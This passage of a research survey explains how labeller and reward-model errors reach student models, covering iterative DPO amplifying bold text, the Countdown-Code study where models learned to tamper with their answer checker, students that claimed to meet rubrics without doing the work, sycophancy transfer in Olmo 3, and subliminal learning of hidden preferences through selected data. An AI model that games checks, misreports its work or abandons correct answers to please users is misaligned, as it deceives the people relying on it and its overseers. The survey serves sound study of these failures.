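Zhang and colleagues also tested whether splitting the labelling into rounds matters. They used a different version of Llama-3-8B, which wrote almost no bold text, and the reward model with both planted biases. One student trained on labels for 60,000 prompts in a single round. Another trained in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, writing new answers before the second and third rounds. The reward model scored the same number of answers in both cases.

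| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| One round of DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

After its first 20,000 prompts, the student trained in repeated rounds used about as much formatting as the student trained in a single round did after all 60,000. Tripling the data in one round therefore made little difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later increase in formatting to the new answers in each round, which let training keep exploiting the reward model's bias.

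If a student uses bold text in 0.37% of its answers, a set of five answers will include a bold one for only about 1.8% of prompts, and the labels for the other prompts can't favour bold text. At a rate of 4.2%, the share of prompts with a bold answer rises to 19%. If the training prompts produce as much bold text as the test prompts do, the second round has about ten times as many prompts whose labels can favour bold text as the first.

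DPO can also amplify a style habit more than imitation would. If the student only imitated the best of five answers, at most 1.85% of its training examples would contain bold text, five times the starting rate. DPO, which also trains against the rejected answer, raised the student's rate of bold text to 4.2% in a single round.

The reference model also affects how strongly DPO trains the student on each pair. The training signal weakens as the student comes to favour the chosen answer more than the reference model does. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest student at the start of every round. This restored the signal to its initial strength, and the penalty for drifting no longer counted drift from earlier rounds.

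The repeated rounds did not obviously harm the student in other ways. Its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%. Its win rate more than tripled, but some of that gain may again reflect the judge's bias towards bold text, since the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the bold version in 89.5% of the test pairs. Another team's model, trained from the same starting point in repeated rounds with a reward model that had seen more preference data, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

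Training each generation of a model on the previous generation's answers doesn't always amplify a habit. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as sycophancy or a superstitious belief in luck, and then trained successive generations this way, with no scorer choosing among the answers. With supervised fine-tuning, each generation started again from the original model, and the trait usually stayed level or faded. With enough data, it could last for 20 generations without growing.

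The exceptions were erratic. A model that started from 24 examples of the belief in luck became more superstitious with each generation, but a model that started from 26 had almost lost the trait by the sixth. In the same work, a trait grew in only 12 of the 270 trials that trained models on whole documents instead of chat answers. When traits grew under supervised fine-tuning, the text usually got worse, and some models ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

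DPO gave a different result. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so every label favoured more of the trait. Traits often grew until they were extreme when each round continued training the latest model, but mostly didn't when each round went back to the original. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each round continued from the last student and the reward model kept pushing in the same direction, and both conditions seem to matter. However, Roe and colleagues' labels are only a stand-in for a biased scorer, because they favoured the newer model's answer regardless of its content.

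### Cheating that appeared only later

Extra bold text is easy to see in a student's answers, but other errors can pass from the labels to the student without showing up until later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The model can also edit the program that checks its answer, so it can pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers kept a separate check that the model couldn't touch, which let them count cheating exactly.

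Researchers had o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed a test that the model could edit. In about 1.2% of the kept solutions, or roughly 190, o4-mini had tampered with the test because it couldn't find a real solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on all the kept solutions, then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with the same test supplying most of the reward.

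This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that a program scores the answers instead of a reward model, and a stronger model writes them instead of the student. A reward model's mistakes are usually less clear-cut than the flaw in a test that a model can rewrite. But both filters fail in the same way, by giving an answer a high score it doesn't deserve and passing it on as a good example.

When Khalifa and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on those examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, only two of eight models learned to cheat by tampering. They then fine-tuned the models that had not, and the rate of cheating immediately afterward was close to zero. During reinforcement learning, several of these models began to cheat within about 100 steps, and two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, eventually cheated more than 96% of the time. Their honest performance fell as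 they cheated more.

Other models barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test it.

The best evidence that the examples caused the cheating comes from a control experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating, more than any other version they tried.

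Reinforcement learning can't reinforce cheating in a student that never cheats, but it can reinforce a habit too rare to show up in a short test. Suppose a student cheats once in 200 attempts. Each training step used 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, so the student would cheat more than once per step on average, and about 130 times in the first 100 steps. The algorithm also rewards each attempt relative to the others on the same puzzle. If the student can't solve a puzzle but cheats on one attempt, only that attempt passes, so only that attempt is reinforced.

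In another experiment, three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, trained on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three started cheating sooner when the share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% in every case, even with the 5% set, which contained only 100 cheats. The original data contained 190 but had left its rate below 20%, so for this model the proportion of cheats seems to matter more than the number.

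The Qwen2.5-3B result is harder to interpret. With 5% cheats in its data, the model levelled off at about 19%, but it had reached about 60% with no fine-tuning. The 1,900 honest examples may have steered it toward solving the puzzles more than the 100 cheats steered it away.

The examples may also have taught the students which way to cheat. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always interfered with the check, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle instead. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the difference.

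Some of the students cheated on other programming tasks too. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the researchers had a language model judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% before training to 38% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems it was 14%. The language model's verdicts showed moderate to substantial agreement with human ones.

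A developer who uses the same reward model to select training answers and later to run reinforcement learning would repeat this arrangement, because the second stage would reward the mistakes that the first stage let into the data. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this case, and they say their findings may not extend to reward models that score ordinary language. But their result means that testing a student right after fine-tuning isn't enough if more training will follow.

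### Claiming to have done the work

A similar problem arose in a study with no known cheating in the data. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained students to answer science questions that each came with a rubric of weighted criteria. A larger teacher model read the rubric and wrote four answers to each question, with instructions to score as high as possible without mentioning the rubric. The students never saw the rubric and trained on all four answers by supervised fine-tuning.

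They then went through reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B judged whether each answer met each criterion. This experiment is further from reward-model labelling than the others, because no scorer selected the answers for fine-tuning and the later scores came from a prompted judge. It is similar in that the teacher wrote its answers to get a high score.

During reinforcement learning, the students increasingly wrote that they had met the requirements instead of meeting them. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, one student described what a derivation would contain and claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A differently trained student, whose answer did set out formulas, got 0.648.

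After 600 steps, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of 4,096 answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score for all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Almost all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, with only 0.02 coming from a separate check of its quotations. The judge could evidently detect the missing content, but its original instructions didn't require it to check.

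By that point the scores had also become much less useful for training. For 41% of the questions, all eight of the student's answers got full marks on the rubric, so training on the judge's score could not favour the better ones.

The judge's weakness was not enough to cause this by itself. Other students went through the same reinforcement learning after a different first stage, in which they wrote their own answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. The search flagged only 1.7% of their answers, and stricter marking lowered their score just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

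Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher, in trying to score well, sometimes included claims of compliance in otherwise good answers. The students would have copied these claims, and reinforcement learning would then have favoured them because the judge accepted them. This is plausible but less well supported than the explanation for Countdown-Code, because Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the teacher's answers contained such claims or repeat the training with the claims removed.

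A second run suggests that the instruction to maximise the score wasn't the only cause. The researchers left that instruction out, but the students developed a different trick of outlining what an answer should discuss without discussing it. One such outline, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, scored 30 out of 30. A simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers, though it can also flag legitimate advice. Stricter marking cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

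Another of their tests comes closer to labelling by score. The teacher wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 health questions, and the judge scored them. Some students trained on the four highest-scoring answers to each question and others on the four lowest. The high-scoring answers gave a small advantage at first, but after 300 steps of reinforcement learning the two groups had similar scores. The test measured only rubric scores, so it doesn't show whether one group had learned more tricks than the other.

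Judges overlook other faults as well. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a story-writing model trained directly on rubric scores became more repetitive (its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6) and inserted meaningless strings of symbols into its sentences. It could develop these habits without learning them from fine-tuning data because the judge penalized them too little.

### The goblin habit

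In the best-known commercial example, OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the cause until after it had released GPT-5.4.

"Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. But OpenAI had also used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score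 the outputs with these words higher.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI also searched the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning and found many examples containing the two words. It found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

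From these measurements, OpenAI infers a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. Its answers then go into the supervised fine-tuning data for later training, which strengthens the habit further.

The first half of this is well supported, because the reward favoured the words and mentions of them increased while the model trained on that reward. However, the audit counts datasets and doesn't give the size of the advantage in each. Mentions also rose in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that the habit spread during reinforcement learning, before anyone reused the answers as training data.

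The evidence that the fine-tuning data passed on the habit is weaker. Finding goblins in that data shows that it could have contributed, but not how much. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits this explanation. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may also have trained on the same reward.

Roe and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers rarely strengthens a trait, which is another reason for caution. If this holds for much larger models, reused answers would be enough to pass the goblin habit on to a new model, but its growth from one model to the next would have to come mainly from the reward. Reused answers could also strengthen the habit if OpenAI had selected them by a score that favoured goblins, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its account how it chose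 them.

The account also leaves open whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge. The case resembles reward-model labelling in one respect, since a scorer's error seems to have reached a student through saved training data, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it used the scorer to select that data.

Few other habits have been traced even this far. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence on models from eight developers and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. They consider preference training a plausible cause of older habits, such as the overuse of "delve", but say the mechanism is unsettled.

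OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, it added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI describes removing the reward and filtering the data together, so its account doesn't show how much each had contributed to the habit. Training one model without the reward and another without the creature words would separate the two effects.

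## Preferences passed on through data that does not show them

OpenAI could find goblins in its training data by searching for the word, but a scorer's preference may also reach a student when none of the selected answers mention it. For example, a scorer with an irrelevant preference for cats might rate some answers slightly higher than others for reasons no reader would notice. One such choice has almost no effect, but a student trained on thousands of choices with the same slight difference can pick up the preference for cats.

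This idea comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

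In that experiment the teacher wrote the data. A reward model only picks among answers that another model wrote, so it has much less opportunity to pass anything on.

### Choosing between lists of numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge can pass on a preference just by picking among a student model's outputs. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B with no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was a second copy of the same model, with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

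The judge didn't state a choice. The researchers calculated how probable each continuation was for the judge with the animal prompt and with a neutral one, and used the difference as the score:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Some students trained on up to 10,000 chosen lists with SFT, and others on up to 30,000 pairs with DPO. Control students trained on lists selected with the neutral prompt alone. The researchers then asked each student to pick its favourite of five animals, using 50 versions of the question, and measured the probability it gave to each animal.

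Magistrali and colleagues also trained students on swapped labels, with the lowest-scoring list as the chosen answer. If the labels carry a preference for cats, swapping them should reduce the student's preference for cats. The total effect in the table is the difference between students trained on the original labels and students trained on the swapped ones. The paper doesn't give a unit, but percentage points seem most likely.

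| Animal | Training | Original labels, against control | Swapped labels, against control | Total effect | Total effect after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | SFT | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | SFT | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | SFT | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

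In the first round, every student moved in the expected direction. The DPO results for cats and lions are the most convincing, because the students with original and swapped labels trained on the same pairs of lists and differed only in which list was labeled better.

For cats, the total effect was 11 times as large with DPO as with SFT. DPO's use of the rejected answers probably explains some of the difference, but DPO also had up to three times as many examples. DPO had little effect for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with.

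In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists and the judge scored them. The total effect grew for all three animals under SFT and shrank for all three under DPO, so the abstract's claim that traits strengthen over repeated rounds fits only the SFT results. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that bold text increased most under repeated DPO. Hidden preferences may therefore not build up the way visible style habits do, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

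The researchers describe each label as carrying one bit of information. But the judge also chooses which two of the five lists go into the pair. It can pick a best and a worst list in 20 ways, so the choice carries about 4.3 bits. That is still far less than the hundreds of bits a teacher can put into an answer it writes itself.

### What the faint differences are

Some of these differences can be identified. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge prompted to like one animal scored them. The judges tended to prefer invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, each animal shifted the judge's preference toward larger or smaller ones, regardless of the animal's real size. Much of this number preference remained when the judge was told that it hated the animal, so most of it seems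 to come from the mere presence of the animal's name in the prompt.

It is less obvious why a student that learns to write slightly larger numbers should also come to like sloths. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation, which they call log-linearity. They represent each system prompt $s$ by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, and each combination of a prompt $p$ and response $r$ by another list $\psi(p,r)$, both roughly 10,000 numbers long. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives approximately the log-probability of the response:

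$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p,r)$$

Adding the instruction "You really love owls" changes $\phi$ in a certain direction. Any response that becomes more probable under this instruction leans in that direction, even if it is about household budgets. Most responses lean very slightly one way or the other.

Fine-tuning makes the training responses more probable when there is no system prompt. In this picture, it does this by moving the model's default $\phi$ toward the sum of the $\psi$ lists for all the training examples. If that sum leans toward owls, the model starts to behave as though it had been given the owl instruction. With preference pairs, the effect depends on how much more the chosen answer leans toward owls than the rejected answer does.

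Suppose the pairs in a dataset lean toward owls by 0.02 on average, but individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 pairs, the lean adds up to 2, while chance typically moves the total by 10 in either direction. Over 30,000 pairs, the lean adds up to 600, while chance typically moves the total by only about 170. Training responds to the total, so it can pick up a preference that nobody could find by reading a few pairs.

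Lecture notes on this work by Syla and Li (2026) describe the effect as bringing out tendencies the model already had. They also state the assumptions that fine-tuning leaves the $\psi$ lists mostly unchanged and that these lists are similar in different models. Both are working hypotheses, and the formula is an approximation.

To test the explanation, Aden-Ali and colleagues used one model to find pairs in ordinary preference datasets whose existing labels leaned toward a particular instruction. They removed the pairs that were openly about the target behaviour and trained students on the rest with DPO. The students learned to favour a certain animal, reply in a foreign language although the training examples were in English, or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The selected pairs also affected students from other model families, as the theory predicts if different models have similar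 $\psi$ lists.

The researchers deliberately selected pairs that would produce this effect. A reward model would not be used to select for it, but developers do use reward models to decide which pairs to keep, so a weaker version could happen by accident.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists several competing explanations for subliminal learning. One is that making the word "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable. Another is that the trait passes through the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Some supposedly hidden preferences also turned out to be visible. In one experiment, filters removed every answer that mentioned a favoured country or religion, but people and language models could often still identify the preference by reading the remaining answers closely.

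### How much of this applies to reward models

None of these experiments used an ordinary reward model, whose score combines everything it responds to. Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the neutral judge's score, which left mainly the effect of the animal prompt. Kim and Choi calculate that in their experiments this kind of subtraction would remove 96% to 99.6% of the judge's influence.

Instead, they used the full score in a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the scores of seven other answers to the same prompt. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of text and pair of animals, but excluded two because the students wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student shifted detectably toward the animal its judge preferred, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one.

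The shifts were small, with the largest changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 18%. The researchers checked which animals the students named in 12 combinations and found a change in only two, which could be chance. But replacing the scores with ranks didn't detectably weaken the effect in the two cases they tested, so labels that keep only the order of the answers could still pass on a preference.

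The judge and student in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment were also built on the same model. When Kim and Choi used judges built on a different model from the student's, they found no transfer in any combination. The judges still had the preference, but it led them to favour different lists, and their choices did not move the student toward the animal. Even a larger judge from the student's own model family had no detectable effect.

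This seems to conflict with Aden-Ali and colleagues' finding that selected pairs work across model families. The data may explain the difference, since different models probably represent ordinary conversations more similarly than strings of random numbers. It may also matter that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected the pairs with the strongest lean. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on, so a natural test for this effect would use a reward model and student with the same base model.

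The results were worse when the judge stated a verdict, as most judges do. Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences", and training on its choices often had the opposite of the expected effect. On all 50 questions, the student trained on the original labels showed a weaker preference for cats than the student trained on swapped labels. A judge with a more deeply trained bias produced the expected result for lions and pandas, but still not for cats.

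A liking for animals is harmless, but Kim and Choi also repeated their experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, students had shifted toward the judge's trait in four of 12 combinations and away from it in two. The effect on the answers implied by the students' probabilities was at most about one percentage point.

### Sycophancy in a real training set

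The most realistic evidence concerns Olmo 3, an open model. Its developers took many of their chosen answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a tiny one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when users objected to a correct answer to a factual question, Olmo 3 abandoned it 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

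The training data had almost nothing that could teach this directly. A search found only 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. The chosen answers weren't more agreeable in general either. When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false claim, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

The large Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and the student seems to have learned this difference. When trained only on pairs from these two models, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which again suggests that the contrast within each pair matters. Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained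 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so this correlation can't fully separate sycophancy from other traits that come with size. No scorer caused the main effect, because the developers chose the preferred answer in each pair by which model wrote it. In the other half of the data, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from a pool of 23 models, much as a reward model might. Training on only those pairs raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. For Tülu 3, another open model with judge-labelled pairs, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO.

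A reward model could still pass on sycophancy this way if it tended to give higher scores to answers from more sycophantic models. When the student writes all the candidates, as in most of the procedures described earlier, none of them come from a more sycophantic model.

### Why results differ between teams

Subliminal learning has been reproduced, but its effect varies by trait and model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the original number experiment, in which the teacher writes the data. With Qwen, students trained on data from a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for students of a neutral teacher. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B showed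 almost no effect for any trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. The adapter's rank limits how many directions the model can change in. They found the strongest effects at middle ranks and none when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, a student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt from its training and 13% with an empty one.

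Feng and colleagues later showed that the pattern across ranks came from using the same learning rate for every adapter. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest adapters showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter picked cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times helped much less than adding new lists.

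The same data can therefore be harmless in one training run and not in another. Feng and colleagues also found that, with pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, strengthening DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model made the effect larger, though it might be expected to limit it. They suggest that a restricted student can easily fit the data by adopting a simple preference.

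### Recovering the hidden preference

If a preference is spread across a dataset, it may be possible to recover a description of it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this by looking for a system prompt that makes the data as probable as possible. When a teacher with a certain prompt wrote the data, no other prompt should fit it better on average. Searching every possible prompt isn't feasible, so their method, SALVE, looks for a close match in three steps:

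1. It puts a block of adjustable numbers where the system prompt would go and tunes them to fit the data, leaving the model itself unchanged.
2. It asks the model to write out its system prompt, which turns these numbers into words.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

When the number lists came from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. An earlier method that also asks the model to put the tuned numbers into words named it in 17 of 20 cases, and seven other search methods never named it.

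SALVE also worked on preference data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts started with 740,000 ordinary pairs and used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to select 25,000 that leaned toward sycophancy and another 25,000 that leaned toward wanting to harm people. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models, four of them unrelated to the model that had selected the pairs. A language model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. A second language model checked whether any guess was right.

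For almost all of the models, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. As a control, the researchers ran SALVE on randomly chosen pairs. The recovered prompts were nearly always generic and scored close to zero, so the method wasn't finding sycophancy or malice in whatever preference data it was given.

The recovered text can include invented details. In one prompt from the sycophancy data, the speaker promised only compliments and then warned of being "very judgmental about carbs". A developer who didn't know the hidden trait would have to work out which parts to believe and which of several runs to trust.

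SALVE also recovered animal preferences from data that had barely changed the Llama students trained on it. Finding a trait in data therefore doesn't mean that a student will learn it, although changes to the training method later brought out the same preferences in those students. All the main tests used data that the researchers had built to contain a hidden trait. Labels from an ordinary reward model would probably favour several things at once, and a single recovered prompt might describe only the most obvious, such as a preference for long answers.

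## Whether a student can outgrow its labels' mistakes

A student can pick up a labeller's mistakes and preferences, but it can also end up more accurate than the labels it trained on. A capable language model already encodes a good deal about what makes an answer correct or useful before it trains on any preference labels, so the labels may only need to bring out that knowledge. If the student learns what most of the labels have in common and ignores those that fit no pattern, it will make fewer mistakes than the labeller. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, because a weaker model supervises a stronger one. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this explanation mathematically, using small two-layer networks that learn a reward.

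### Which errors a student can ignore

Random errors mostly just increase the amount of data a student needs. If a labeller is wrong 20% of the time at random, most labels for every kind of pair are still right, so a student that fits them as well as possible will pick the better answer every time.

Suppose the labeller is still wrong 20% of the time, but only on pairs where the worse answer is longer, and these make up 25% of the data. Within that group, 80% of the labels are wrong. The rule that fits the labels best is to always pick the longer answer, which is right for only 75% of pairs. A student that learns this rule is less accurate than its labeller because it gets every pair in that group wrong, while the labeller gets 80% of them wrong.

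With enough data, a student can outgrow all of its labels' errors only if most labels are right within each kind of pair it can tell apart. Greater ability could help or hurt, since a more capable student is better at recognising good answers but may also be better at recognising where the labeller goes wrong, and so learn to reproduce those errors.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with science questions. They trained simple classifiers, some as labellers and one as the student, on the internal features that a language model had computed for each question. The labellers could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any labeller exactly. The student did little better than its labeller. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels, flipping them at random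 until they were only as accurate as the labeller's, it became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random noise to a labeller's labels, the student roughly recovered the labeller's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes a similar point in theory. A simplified student that fits the labels as closely as its features allow picks up only the part of the labeller's error that those features can express. The less accurate of two labellers can therefore be the better teacher if the student can't reproduce its mistakes.

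### OpenAI's test on ChatGPT comparisons

Burns and colleagues ran some of their main experiments on the human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They trained a small reward model on half of the comparisons and had it give the other half soft labels, which are probabilities instead of verdicts. They then trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model separately on human labels, to see how well it could do with the best labels available.

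They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeller}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model trained on correct labels. In one image experiment, the labeller was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so the PGR was 41.5%. A PGR of 0% means the student was no better than its labeller, and a PGR of 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

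On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a question is correct, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak labellers and often above 50% for the largest students. On the ChatGPT comparisons it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. For example, if the small reward model agreed with people 60% of the time and the ceiling model 70%, a typical student would agree with them about 61% of the time.

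Burns and colleagues don't know why reward modelling did so much worse, but some of the loss came from copying the labeller. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose early in training, then started falling before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that peak requires human labels. Students also agreed with their labellers more often than the labellers were right, so they must have copied some of their mistakes.

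Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but it may hold only when the mistakes are hard to imitate. In an extreme test on language tasks, the researchers added the labeller's answer to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A reward model built on the same language model as the student might also be easy to imitate, because the student would already have the features behind the reward model's mistakes.

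For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the larger student model to write the answers in the comparison data, good and bad alike, without showing it which ones people preferred. Adding this step before training on the weak labels raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and combining it with ideal stopping brought the PGR to 30–40%. On the language tasks, they had more success with a loss that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions even when they differ from the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

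The students in the ChatGPT experiment were reward models, and the researchers didn't use them to train a chatbot. PGR also measures only average accuracy. A student could recover 10% of the gap by getting better at judging code and still prefer long answers as strongly as its labeller did.

The measure can also mislead when the ceiling is low. In the image experiment, a less capable student reached only 60.7% but had a higher PGR, 57.8%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. In a later experiment on preference data, the ceiling was only 0.08 points above the labeller, so a student that gained 1.23 points had a PGR of 1,537.5%.

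### Students tested on other datasets

That later experiment, from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether students trained on weak labels can judge unfamiliar comparisons. It used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In each dataset, a reward model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters trained on half of the training data and labelled the other half for a student with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the student on that dataset and on the other two of the same type.

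The table gives the results for Llama models that learned from HelpSteer3. The last row shows how well the larger model does when trained on the correct labels of the dataset it is tested on.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
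| Larger model, HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Larger model, the tested dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

With ordinary training, the student beat its labeller on all three datasets. But on Anthropic Helpful it was right only 54.4% of the time, little better than guessing, and a developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would have missed this. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its labeller by 3.1 points on that dataset but had no advantage on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

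The weak labels explain only part of this. On Anthropic Helpful, the HelpSteer3 student was 18.2 points less accurate than the larger model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels. Replacing the weak labels with HelpSteer3's own would have closed only 6.6 points of that gap. The remaining 11.7 come from training on a different dataset. Across all 24 transfers from one dataset to another, the average gap was 6.37 points, and the weak labels accounted for 1.15 of them.

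Students with ordinary training at least matched their labellers in 23 of the 24 transfers. Their accuracy fell on unfamiliar datasets, but their average gain over the labeller was larger there (2.4 points) than on familiar ones (1.2), partly because labellers also did badly on unfamiliar data.

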